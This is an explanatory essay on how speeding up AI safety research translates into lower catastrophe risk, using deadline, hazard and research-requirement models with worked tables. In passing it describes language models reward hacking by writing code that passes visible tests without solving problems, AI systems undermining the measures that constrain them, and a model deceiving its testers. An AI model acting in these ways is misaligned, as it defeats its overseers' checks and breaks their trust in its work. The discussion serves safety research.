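# How Months of Faster AI Safety Research Translate into Lower Catastrophe Risk

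## Why a month of faster research can be worth a great deal or nothing

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system acting against the wishes of the people who run it. Much of this research aims to produce safety techniques, which are methods of training, testing, monitoring or restricting an AI system that make some kind of harm less likely once a developer applies them. Because techniques take time to find, people naturally describe a research team's achievement in units of time, for example by saying that it developed a method six months early. It is much harder to tell how far those six months reduced the risk of a catastrophe, and they may have reduced it a great deal or not at all.

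The main catastrophe considered in this literature is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining the measures that constrain them. Experts disagree about how likely either is. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. A safety technique can address any of these three conditions.

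Inoculation prompting, which works on propensity, is a simple, recent example. Developers often train a language model on example answers, and the model picks up whatever the examples contain, including cheating. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), the examples were pieces of code that passed the one visible test without solving the problem, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. The researchers kept the bad answers but changed each training prompt to ask explicitly for code that would pass the given test and nothing else. After training, they removed that instruction and asked for code in the normal way. The model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same answers without the instruction. Their explanation is that a model that already cheats on request doesn't have to learn cheating as a general habit. The technique's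 main limitation is that a developer must know in advance which behaviour to inoculate against.

### What would have happened anyway

In the same month, October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published their own paper on the technique, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it on other problems, such as models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Wichers and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that they discovered both teams were testing the same idea, and that they took its name from Daniel Tan.

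If the Wichers team had never started, the basic method of inoculation prompting would still have arrived that October, or at most a little later. Some detail would have been missing, since by Wichers and colleagues' account the other paper did not measure how well models learn new capabilities under the technique. A piece of work's *counterfactual* is what would have happened without it, and its *speed-up* is how much sooner it makes a safety technique ready. For the basic method, the speed-up from either team alone was probably a matter of weeks.

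Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his work on how to value research that solvable problems will probably get solved eventually, so the main effect of extra work is to solve them sooner. A contributor to the forum thread *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* says the same about safety algorithms, writing that any of them "likely would have been developed later if effective".

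That assumption needs more support than one matching pair of papers, which shows only that double discovery can happen. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* finds that the rate is low. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked out the structure for about 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. If a team drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years.

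That figure is for an average idea, though. Proteins whose importance scientists could see beforehand attracted far more teams, and if the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the probability of going twenty years without one falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that there is a lot of redundancy among ideas whose importance is visible in advance, and little among others. Even at 10% a year, rediscovery takes ten years on average, so the original discovery brings the idea forward by about a decade, which would be an enormous speed-up in AI. These rates come from slower fields than machine learning, and they probably understate how quickly a crowded field would fill an obvious gap.

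Developers could also have replaced a missing safety technique with a different one that works about as well. If nobody had thought of inoculation prompting, someone might have found another way to stop models from learning to cheat, such as cleaning up the training examples. The time a team saves therefore depends on when developers would otherwise have had any comparable solution, not on when someone would have rediscovered the same idea. If the problem is conspicuous, they would probably have had one fairly soon after the actual date, but an obscure problem may never have been solved, and a team that solves it deserves credit for more than a few months.

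### Benefits that continue every year

In a 2014 essay, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt worked out the value of speeding up research in general, focusing on problems whose solutions keep producing benefits. A malaria vaccine, for example, protects people every year after it arrives, so getting it a year early adds a year of protection, and earlier is always better. He contrasts this with breaking a cipher to read one message. If the message gives the hour of an attack, codebreakers who finish after the attack have achieved nothing, and those who finish a month ahead may be no better off than those who finish a week ahead. He builds his formula for problems like the vaccine and says the cipher needs a different model.

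Suppose a problem is solved once the world has spent a certain total on it, and someone adds one dollar today while everybody else spends as before. The running total is then a dollar higher in every later year, so it reaches the required level slightly sooner. If the solution would have come in year *n*, when spending is *R(n)* dollars a year, the extra dollar brings it forward by 1/*R(n)* years. At 5 billion dollars a year, that is about six thousandths of a second. If *B(n)* is the yearly benefit of having the solution, valued in today's money, the extra dollar produces a benefit of *B(n)*/*R(n)*.

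Nobody knows *n* in advance, so each year counts in proportion to the probability *p(n)* that the discovery falls in it:

$$\text{expected gain per dollar} = \sum_n p(n)\,\frac{B(n)}{R(n)}$$

To turn this into something usable on the back of an envelope, Cotton-Barratt assumes that spending grows at a steady rate, that the benefit stays at a constant *B*, and, because the difficulty is uncertain, that every further doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring the solution, up to some limit. The growth rate then cancels out. Faster growth raises the chance of success in any given year, but it also makes today's dollar a smaller part of the flow by the time success comes, and for modest growth the two effects roughly offset each other. What remains is

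$$\text{expected gain per dollar} \approx \frac{p\,B}{R(0)\,\ln(y/z)}$$

where *R(0)* is current yearly spending, *z* is everything spent so far, *y* is some larger total, and *p* is the probability that the problem has yielded by the time spending reaches *y*.

His worked example is nuclear fusion, and a follow-up post, *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, explains where the numbers come from. Yearly spending is 5 billion dollars, of which 1.5 billion came from a quick search and the rest is an allowance for resources other than money. The yearly benefit of working fusion power, which the post calls guesswork, is 1,000 billion dollars, or a bit over 1% of the world economy. The chance of success is 50% by the time resources reach 100 times today's level, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. The gain is therefore (0.5 × 1,000) / (5 × 4.6), or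 about 22 dollars for each dollar spent.

That calculation has two factors. If the solution were certain to arrive this year, an extra dollar would gain 1,000/5 = 200 dollars. The second factor, 0.5/4.6 or roughly 0.11, accounts for the chance that fusion never works, or works only after spending has grown so much that an extra dollar today barely changes the date.

Cotton-Barratt also counts a smaller gain: if the problem is solved early, other funders can spend the last of their money on something else. He thinks this will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of 2, and that his modelling assumptions will in most cases introduce an error of no more than two or three times. The guesses that go into the formula can introduce larger errors. In the comments under *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, one person's estimate for anti-ageing research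 was a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the figure they had produced earlier for a conference talk.

Still, under the formula's assumptions, every month gained is worth the same amount. Bringing fusion forward by a month is worth a twelfth of $1,000 billion, or about $83 billion, whether that month falls in 2035 or 2055.

### Benefits that depend on a deadline

Loss of control is much closer to the cipher, because it has a *deadline*, a moment after which a technique can no longer prevent the catastrophe. By then, the dangerous system is already beyond anyone's control, or people have already made the decision that the technique would have informed. *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* puts the deadline at today, as a thought experiment about which safety techniques people would actually use if a sudden increase in computing power pushed machine learning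 to risky levels overnight. The answer relies mainly on methods that the leading laboratories already know, above all training models on human feedback with the best evaluations available. Techniques that would have been ready next spring are not part of it.

When there is a deadline, one month of speed-up can be worth far more than another. Suppose a technique will be ready on 1 June 2031 and the deadline is 1 April. Speeding it up by one month achieves nothing, because 1 May is still too late. Speeding it up by two months gets it ready just in time and secures its full benefit, and a third month adds nothing. If the technique had been due in February 2031 or in 2040, none of these speed-ups would have mattered. Credit is also hard to divide. If two teams save one month each, the technique would have been late if either team had not contributed, so each can truthfully say that its month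 made the whole difference.

The term *B(n)*/*R(n)* fails here because it credits a dollar with part of a year's benefit whenever it brings the solution forward, however late the solution comes. If the deadline passed in 2031 and the solution comes in 2040, finding it slightly earlier in 2040 gains nothing, but the formula still counts a benefit. The true gain from a small shift is zero unless the deadline falls between the old date and the new one, in which case it is the full value of preventing the catastrophe. One commenter on *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* asked how the method would handle risks to human survival, where *B* might be close to infinite, and the reply was that comparing such work with other goods would take extra tools. But the timing of the benefit is as much a problem as its size, because an enormous *B* would make every month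 of speed-up look enormously valuable, including months that do not help prevent the catastrophe.

For AI, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replaces the yearly stream of benefits with the probability that an extra unit of work solves the safety problem by the time the world needs the solution. The total amount of work done before that point is what matters in this model, so a solution that arrives a decade early is worth no more than one that arrives the day before it is needed.

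Few real safety techniques matter only at the deadline. A coding assistant that cheats less is useful to customers from the first day, so releasing it a month earlier gives them an extra month of that benefit. A technique can also matter by leading to better ones. *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* predicts that today's algorithms will help mainly by speeding up the development of later ones. In that case, a month saved now counts if it also speeds up work on the techniques developers are using when the deadline comes. But the sum of the everyday benefits is not a measure of how much catastrophe risk has fallen.

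Converting months into risk therefore requires the length of the speed-up, an estimate of when the technique would have been ready without the work, and an estimate of when the deadline will fall. Neither date is known, so each estimate should be a probability distribution. The reduction in risk depends on how likely the technique would be, without the work, to miss the deadline by less than the time saved.

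A finished technique also has to be adopted before it can reduce risk. Casper and Mindermann, who helped lead the writing of the Singapore Consensus, observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. Both the research and the *adoption lag*, the time a developer takes to put a finished technique to work on the systems that matter, must be over before the deadline. The last two quantities are the probability of catastrophe if the technique comes too late, and how much of that probability the technique would remove if it came in time, given whatever other safeguards are in place by then.

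## The chance that a speed-up makes a late technique timely

Let *S* be the date on which a safety technique would be ready without some extra piece of work, and let *D* be the deadline. The difference between them is the *shortfall*:

$$G = S - D$$

*G* is positive if the technique comes too late and negative if it comes with time to spare. If developers would need three months to adopt the technique, the deadline for finishing it is three months earlier.

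A speed-up of length *d* moves the readiness date to *S* − *d*. That changes the outcome only if the technique was going to be late, and late by no more than *d*:

$$0 < G \le d$$

Nobody knows either date, so *G* has a probability distribution. *G* is negative if the technique is early and positive if it is late. A speed-up of *d* raises the chance of being on time by the area under the probability density curve between 0 and *d*. The curve is almost flat over a stretch as short as a month, so the area is close to that of a rectangle of width *d* and height *f*<sub>G</sub>(0), the density of the shortfall at zero. If that density is 0.1 per year, a one-month speed-up raises the chance of being on time by about 0.1/12, or 0.8 percentage points.

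Being on time is worth only as much as the technique can do. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if the technique misses the deadline, minus the probability if developers have it in use by then. The formula is

$$\text{risk reduction} \approx r \, d \, f_G(0)$$

In the worked figures below, *r* is 1 unless another value is given, as if missing the deadline meant certain catastrophe and meeting it meant certain safety. For a technique that removes 10 percentage points of risk, the figures that use *r* = 1 would be one-tenth as large.

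### What a month is worth at different shortfalls

Suppose *G* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, here called its spread. Its density at zero is

$$f_G(0) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$$

With a mean of 2 years and a spread of 3, the fraction is 0.133 and the exponential is 0.80, so the density is about 0.106 per year. A one-month speed-up then raises the chance that the technique is timely by 0.89 percentage points. The table gives this case and four others, all of which are illustrations, not forecasts for real techniques.

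| Mean shortfall | Spread | Chance that the technique is late | Gain from one month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3 years | 50% | 1.11 |
| 2 years | 3 years | 75% | 0.89 |
| 6 years | 3 years | 98% | 0.15 |
| −6 years (early) | 3 years | 2% | 0.15 |
| 2 years | 10 years | 58% | 0.33 |

Speeding up research by a month is worth most when the technique is expected to arrive close to the time it is needed. If the technique is on course to be six years late, a month will almost certainly leave it late, and if it is on course to be six years early, it would almost certainly have been in time anyway. The formula gives a month the same value in both cases, although the first is far more dangerous.

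People who work on AI safety disagree about which situation they are in. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). On that estimate, all future alignment research could remove at most 5 to 8 percentage points of extinction risk. So *r* is small too, and even the 0.89 in the table would shrink to 0.07 or less.

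At the other extreme, *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* argues that the world is "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than humans and therefore needs a long pause in development. The formula supports asking for years in that situation. With a mean shortfall of 6 years and a spread of 3, the first month gains only 0.15 points, but each month saved moves the peak of the curve closer to zero, so the next month gains slightly more. A three-year speed-up gains 13.6 points, whereas 36 months at 0.15 each would come to 5.4. In the comfortable case each successive month gains less, and three years gain only 2.1 points. The rectangle is therefore a good approximation for the few months one team might save, but not for the combined effect of a whole field.

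A wider spread can raise or lower the value of a month. When the mean shortfall is 2 years, widening the spread from 3 years to 10 lowers the value from 0.89 to 0.33, because probability moves away from zero in both directions. When the mean is 6 years, the same change raises the value from 0.15 to 0.28, because a close race becomes more likely. For a given mean, a month is worth most when the spread equals the mean.

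The chance of being in time is different from the value of a month. *Safety timelines how long will it take to solve alignment*, a forum post from the research group Apart Research, calculates the chance. Purely as an illustration, it uses a normal distribution for the date on which researchers solve alignment, centred on 2037 with a spread of ten years. It then compares random draws from that distribution with draws from a public forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, will arrive. The solution came first in 58.73% of cases.

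That percentage is the area under the curve of *G* to the left of zero, but the value of a month depends on the curve's height at zero. The post's method draws the two dates independently, so this height is an average of heights on the readiness curve and cannot exceed that curve's peak. For a spread of ten years, the peak is 0.04 per year, so a month is worth at most 0.33 percentage points, whatever the AGI forecast.

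### When the two dates move together

The dates are probably not independent, and the link between them changes the spread of the shortfall. If *S* has spread *σ*<sub>S</sub>, *D* has spread *σ*<sub>D</sub>, and their correlation is *ρ*, then

$$\sigma_G^2 = \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_D^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_S\,\sigma_D$$

A positive correlation means that an early deadline tends to come with an early technique. This could happen because AI systems help with all kinds of research, so the advances that bring the deadline closer also speed up safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the view that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones.

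Competition, by contrast, makes the correlation between the deadline and the technique's arrival date negative. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a fierce race gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities, which leaves less for safety. The deadline then comes earlier and the technique later, which also raises the mean shortfall.

Suppose each date has a spread of 3 years. These figures again illustrate the formula:

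| Correlation | Spread of *G* | Gain from one month, mean shortfall 2 years | Gain from one month, mean shortfall 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.2 years | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 4.2 years | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 years | 0.82 | 0.0001 |

If the dates of the AI deadline and the safety technique have a correlation of 0.9, someone can be very unsure when the deadline will fall and still be confident that the technique will arrive about six years after it. A one-month speed-up then adds almost nothing to the chance that the technique arrives in time. Estimating the value of a month therefore requires a view of how far apart the two dates are likely to be in the same future, as well as a careful forecast of each date.

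### A race between two constant rates

A bell curve suits dates that people can roughly schedule, but some techniques depend on a single insight that might come at any time. It may be more natural to give these techniques the same chance of arriving in every month. Let the technique arrive at a constant rate *a* per year and the deadline at a constant rate *b*, independently of each other. The average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*b* years.

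The deadline comes first with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*). If it does, the technique is no closer than it was at the start, because a constant rate has no memory. The chance that it would have followed within a short time *d* is about *ad*. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{gain} \approx d\,\frac{ab}{a+b} = \frac{d}{1/a + 1/b}$$

A year of speed-up raises the chance that the technique arrives in time by one divided by the sum of the two average waits in years. If both waits average 5 years, the gain is 1/10 per year of speed-up, or 0.83 percentage points per month. If the technique takes 20 years on average instead, the gain is 1/25 per year, or 0.33 points per month. The gain falls much more gently as the technique's average wait grows than it does under a bell curve, because a technique with a long average wait could still arrive soon.

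Few research programmes are like that. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) keeps a constant rate for the deadline, which it calls AGI ruin, but lets the research have any shape. Suppose a plan takes *t* years once it has begun, and an intervention lets it begin in year *s*<sub>1</sub> instead of year *s*<sub>2</sub>. The intervention helps if ruin would have come between *t* + *s*<sub>1</sub> and *t* + *s*<sub>2</sub>. Averaging over the possible lengths of the plan gives

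$$\int_0^\infty f_X(t)\,\bigl[F_A(t+s_2) - F_A(t+s_1)\bigr]\,dt$$

where *f*<sub>X</sub> is the density of the plan's length and *F*<sub>A</sub>(*t*) is the probability that ruin has come by year *t*. This integral works for any distributions as long as the two dates are independent. The post's short version is *fn*, where *n* is the number of years saved and *f* is the yearly probability of ruin around the time the plan finishes. Like the tables above, it assumes that ruin is otherwise certain.

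The worked example there is a plan to raise human intelligence and then have the enhanced people solve alignment. They have no chance of success for the first 20 years after the enhancement method exists, and then go through ten consecutive stages that average two years each. Ruin has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Getting the method in 5 years rather than 10 lowers the probability of ruin by 2.3 percentage points, or about 0.04 points per month. That is less than a twentieth of the 0.83 above, because a plan that needs about 40 years will usually finish long after the deadline.

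The effect of changing the yearly chance of ruin depends on how the research is modeled. In the post, getting the method in 10 years rather than 15 is worth 1.8 points when that chance is 5% and 3.1 points when it is 3%, because the plan is then more likely to finish in time. In the race between two constant rates, lowering the yearly chance of ruin always makes a month gained less valuable.

### Danger that continues until the technique arrives

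Some dangers have no single deadline. Suppose that for as long as a technique is missing, there is a probability *h* per year of a catastrophe that the technique would prevent. Having it sooner by *d* years removes *d* years of exposure:

$$\text{gain} \approx h\,d$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% per year, a one-month speed-up lowers it by 0.083 percentage points, whether the technique arrives in 2030 or 2045. This is Cotton-Barratt's vaccine case, with protection from catastrophe as the yearly benefit. However late a technique arrives, it protects people from then on, as long as the catastrophe hasn't already happened. The formula needs a small correction for that condition, because after 15 years at 1% per year, there is an 86% chance that the catastrophe hasn't happened.

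The model with two constant rates is a version of the same thing. Its formula is *b* multiplied by *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the yearly hazard multiplied by the chance that the technique arrives before the catastrophe. When *b* is small, that chance is close to 1, so the result is close to the yearly hazard. In all these models, a month of speed-up is worth the probability that the opportunity to prevent the catastrophe disappears during that month. The models differ in how they distribute that probability over time. A continuing hazard of about 10.6% per year would give the 0.89 points in the first table.

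The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks helps in choosing a model. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains, a state risk comes from being in a vulnerable situation and builds up over the years, like the risk of an asteroid strike or nuclear war. A step risk comes from a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and largely ends once the event is over.

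The shortfall formula suits a technique for aligning the first system able to escape human control, because that technique addresses a step risk. It also suits research meant to inform a single deployment decision. Misuse of AI models already on sale and accidents in systems people run every day are closer to state risks. A better filter against weapons instructions, for example, does some good whenever it arrives. But if models are becoming more capable, *h* will rise, and a month saved later will be worth more than a month saved now.

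*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives rough numbers for both kinds of risk. It estimates the state risks from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003% per year in total, so ending all of them a month early would lower the risk by 0.00025 percentage points. For AI, it guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about 1 point, or 0.083 points a month. The shortfall formula gives the same answer for a technique that removes a 50% risk and is equally likely to be ready in any of the next fifty years, so the figure is low partly because the technique's timing is so uncertain. The paper calls these estimates very uncertain.

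Loss of control may involve both one-off and ongoing risk. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a single extinction event at an unknown date, but its author finds models with ongoing risk more realistic and avoided them mainly because they were too hard to solve. Gan's model includes both kinds of risk. State hazard builds up each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard comes with each gain in capability.

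Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe over that period from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the scenario's numbers as what such judgments imply, not as estimates. The hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%.

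A continuing hazard that rises as steeply as the one in the scenario behaves much like a deadline. Under the scenario's equations, having a technique that removed all the remaining danger as soon as developers used it one month sooner would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.5 percentage points in the first month, 3.4 points in the thirteenth and 23 points in the eighteenth. After that, having it sooner would make no difference, because the scenario counts no later danger.

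In Gan's own model, safety knowledge accumulates rather than arriving as an all-or-nothing technique, and a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A one-month head start at the beginning would therefore cut the risk from 75% to about 72%. A month of research helps even if it doesn't finish anything, so its value depends much less on how close a technique's completion date is to the date it's needed. It does depend on the 8.3%, which Gan chose to fit another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

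The choice of model also affects how faster safety research compares with slower AI development. In the shortfall formula, postponing the deadline by a month helps exactly as much as finishing the technique a month sooner, because only the gap between the two dates counts. This is no longer true when the hazard continues. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the total hazard falls for each extra month that development takes, and finds that it can rise instead. If all the danger comes from having AI models in use, at a constant rate apart from the protection that safety knowledge provides, slowing development by a month only adds a month of exposure, while finishing the safety research a month sooner adds no exposure.

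## Models in which safety needs a fixed amount of research

The shortfall formula starts from the date a technique will be ready. Several models derive that date from the research behind the technique. In these models, research accumulates, and the technique becomes good enough to use when the total reaches a fixed amount, its *work requirement*. Nobody knows the requirement in advance. The only part of the research history that matters is whether the total has reached the requirement when advanced AI arrives.

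Let *x* be the total amount of research done by the deadline, and let *W* be the work requirement, with probability density *f*<sub>W</sub>. If research is accumulating at *v* units per year around the deadline, a speed-up of *d* years makes the total larger by *vd*. The chance that the technique is in time then rises by

$$\text{gain} \approx d\,v\,f_W(x)$$

For a known deadline, *v* times *f*<sub>W</sub>(*x*) is the density of the shortfall at zero, so this formula agrees with the earlier one. It separates how much research is done in a month from how likely that much extra research is to close a shortfall.

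### Step, S-curve and logarithm

If people knew how much research safety required, the chance of success would be zero below that amount and one above it. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models one-off problems this way but treats the required amount as uncertain. The chance of success then rises gradually with total research, and each extra unit of work raises it by the probability that this unit is the one that meets the requirement.

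Someone who knows the requirement to within ten or twenty per cent gets an S-curve, which is nearly flat at first, steep around the expected requirement and flat again afterwards. For many research problems, though, people don't even know the order of magnitude. The Global Priorities Project has in mind cases where, for any amount *X*, they would put no more than about 30% on the requirement lying between *X* and 10*X*. It suggests treating every doubling between a smallest and a largest plausible value as equally likely to contain the requirement, which is also the assumption in Cotton-Barratt's fusion formula. The chance that a total of *x* is enough is then

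$$\frac{\ln(x/w_{\min})}{\ln(w_{\max}/w_{\min})}$$

and one more unit of work adds

$$\frac{k}{x}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\ln(w_{\max}/w_{\min})}$$

If each tenfold increase in total research raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, *k* is 0.3/ln 10, or about 0.13. Adding 1% to the total then raises the chance of success by 0.13 percentage points, and doubling the total raises it by 9 points.

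The table shows how the gain from 10 extra researcher-years, in percentage points, depends on the choice of curve and on how much research the field has done when AI arrives. The step curve jumps at 1,000 researcher-years. The S-curve is centred there and rises from 27% at 900 to 73% at 1,100. The logarithmic curve spreads the requirement from 10 to 21,500 researcher-years. All of these numbers are illustrative.

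| Researcher-years done by arrival | Step | S-curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 1.24 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 900 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| 995 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

For a field that will have done only 100 researcher-years, the S-curve and the logarithmic curve differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. On the S-curve, a small field gains little from slightly more work, though enormous growth may be worthwhile. On the logarithmic curve, any amount of work helps, and the earliest work is the most valuable.

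To express the logarithmic curve in months, suppose a field works at a constant pace for ten years. One more month increases its total research by 1/120, which is worth about 0.11 percentage points when *k* is 0.13. The figure is different for a growing field because it does most of its work near the end.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the requirement follows a bell curve, lies between these cases. The gain from extra work is still *k*/*x*, but *k* is largest near the median requirement and shrinks on either side. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, *k* is 0.17 at the median and 0.11 at one-tenth or ten times the median. For someone that uncertain, the logarithmic curve is a reasonable approximation over a wide range.

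Some models have no threshold. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to AGI, the probability of safe AGI is almost zero without safety research and approaches certainty as research time grows, with each extra month adding less than the one before. A constant yearly chance of finding the decisive insight would give a curve like that. Such a curve can't represent a field that must work for years before any of its research improves safety, which is the situation many pessimists about alignment think they are in.

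If a field has done *z* units of work without solving the problem, the requirement must be larger than *z*, so the Global Priorities Project cuts off the lower part of the distribution and rescales the rest. The next unit of work then has a 1/(*z* ln(*w*<sub>max</sub>/*z*)) chance of solving the problem. In the table's example, this raises the value of 10 more researcher-years after 900 unsuccessful ones from 0.14 to 0.35 points. The adjustment is valid only if researchers would have recognised success. An alignment method could pass every test on current models and still fail on the first model able to deceive its testers, so researchers may not know whether they have met the requirement. If the problem might be impossible, the gain must also be multiplied by the chance that a solution exists.

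The logarithmic curve may be more than a convenient way to express ignorance. Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields should follow it too if they have many separate problems, the difficulties of those problems range over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each further group takes about ten times the resources of the last and brings about the same benefit. As some evidence for this, Cotton-Barratt points out that the running total of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line over time, although resources grew exponentially. That is the pattern to expect if progress follows the logarithm of resources, although he doubts that the exhaustion of easy problems is the whole explanation.

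When resources grow exponentially, their logarithm grows linearly, so this pattern follows from the argument, although he doubts that running out of easy problems fully explains it.

He also expects the rule to fail at the beginning and end of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square root instead of a logarithm in young fields. Quadrupling the total halves the value of the next unit on a square-root curve, but quarters it on a logarithmic one. AI safety is young enough for this difference to matter. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* makes a more basic objection, that assuming the promise of different lines of inquiry spans many orders of magnitude comes close to assuming the conclusion. And if a technique needs 1,000 units of routine testing as well as an unpredictable insight, no total below 1,000 can be enough, however uncertain people are about the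 insight.

### Dickens's model of when to spend

The model with a single extinction event mentioned above comes from Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), which examines how quickly donors should spend on AI safety if it needs a fixed amount of research. One donor controls all the money for safety research and decides once per decade how much to spend, for up to two centuries. Spending turns into research instantly and at any scale, and unspent money earns a return. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, humanity survives, and the donor gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of the money left over. Otherwise, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

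A dollar spent on research now counts no matter when AGI arrives, while a dollar invested for ten years at 5% buys $1.63 of research but is useless if AGI arrives in the meantime. If extra research were equally likely to make the difference between too little research and enough at every arrival date, investing would be better as long as the chance of AGI within the decade was below 39%. Dickens's calculation is more complicated, but this trade-off is the main reason the best schedule in his model spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely to come soon.

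If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, which matched expert surveys at the time, the donor's spending peaks at about 3% of capital per year. If the median is 100 years away, the donor spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% per year. If the median is ten years away, the donor spends 5% per year in the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

The finding that shorter timelines call for faster spending is easier to believe than the 5% ceiling. An earlier draft, which gave no value to leftover money, also found that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but in it the donor spent a much larger share each decade, and in some conditions all of the money. The 5% ceiling therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a donor wants money after AGI. Dickens wrote that his model was not correct, though it might still be right in the ways that matter.

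Dickens later arrived at much higher giving rates under different assumptions. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. It includes no required amount of research and no investment return. The donor would like to give equal amounts every year until the singularity, and averages over the possible dates. If five years and ten years are equally likely, the donor gives 15% of the original money per year for five years and 5% per year for the next five. With a median of seven years, the donor gives around 20% in the first year, about four times the highest rate in the 2021 essay, and less each year afterwards.

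### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, let spending vary continuously and replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with an S-curve. Their full model has about 40 inputs, but they also give a simplified version. If *M* is money, *s* is yearly spending, *i* is the return on investments and *x* is total research, it reads

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = iM - s, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = s^{\eta}$$

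$$U = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(x(t)-x_*)}}\,dt$$

The first equation describes a bank balance. In the second, *η* sets how quickly returns to spending diminish within a year. The fraction in the third is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*. It equals one half when research reaches *x*<sub>*</sub>, and *l* sets how steeply it rises with research. Weighting that chance by *p*(*t*), the probability density of AGI arriving at *t*, and integrating over *t* gives *U*, the overall chance of success. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that maximizes *U*.

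Their guess for *η* is 0.3, so doubling the spending raises the pace of research by only 23%, and doubling the pace takes about ten times the spending. Spending ten years' budget in one year produces about two years' worth of research. In this model, a large speed-up therefore has to come from sustained spending rather than a late rush of money.

The full model adds influence over AI developers as a second thing to buy alongside research, and success depends on both. Research loses 3% of its value per year, so work done ten years before AGI still keeps about 74% of its original value. Influence loses 25% per year.

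The best schedules spend between 5% and 35% of capital per year in the first decade. Actual spending was at most 3%, by the essay's estimate. If safety is hard, the best rate is 35% when the median date for AGI is 2030. It is close to 5% when the median is 2050, because money saved now can help research reach the steep part of the S-curve later. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the best rate is about 12%. When Cook later put probability distributions on nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4–6% per year.

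Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting amount of money from its baseline of $4 billion. *U* here includes a discount of 2% per year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

| Starting money, as a multiple of the baseline | *U* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.317 |
| 1.1 | 0.332 |
| 1.5 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 0.668 |

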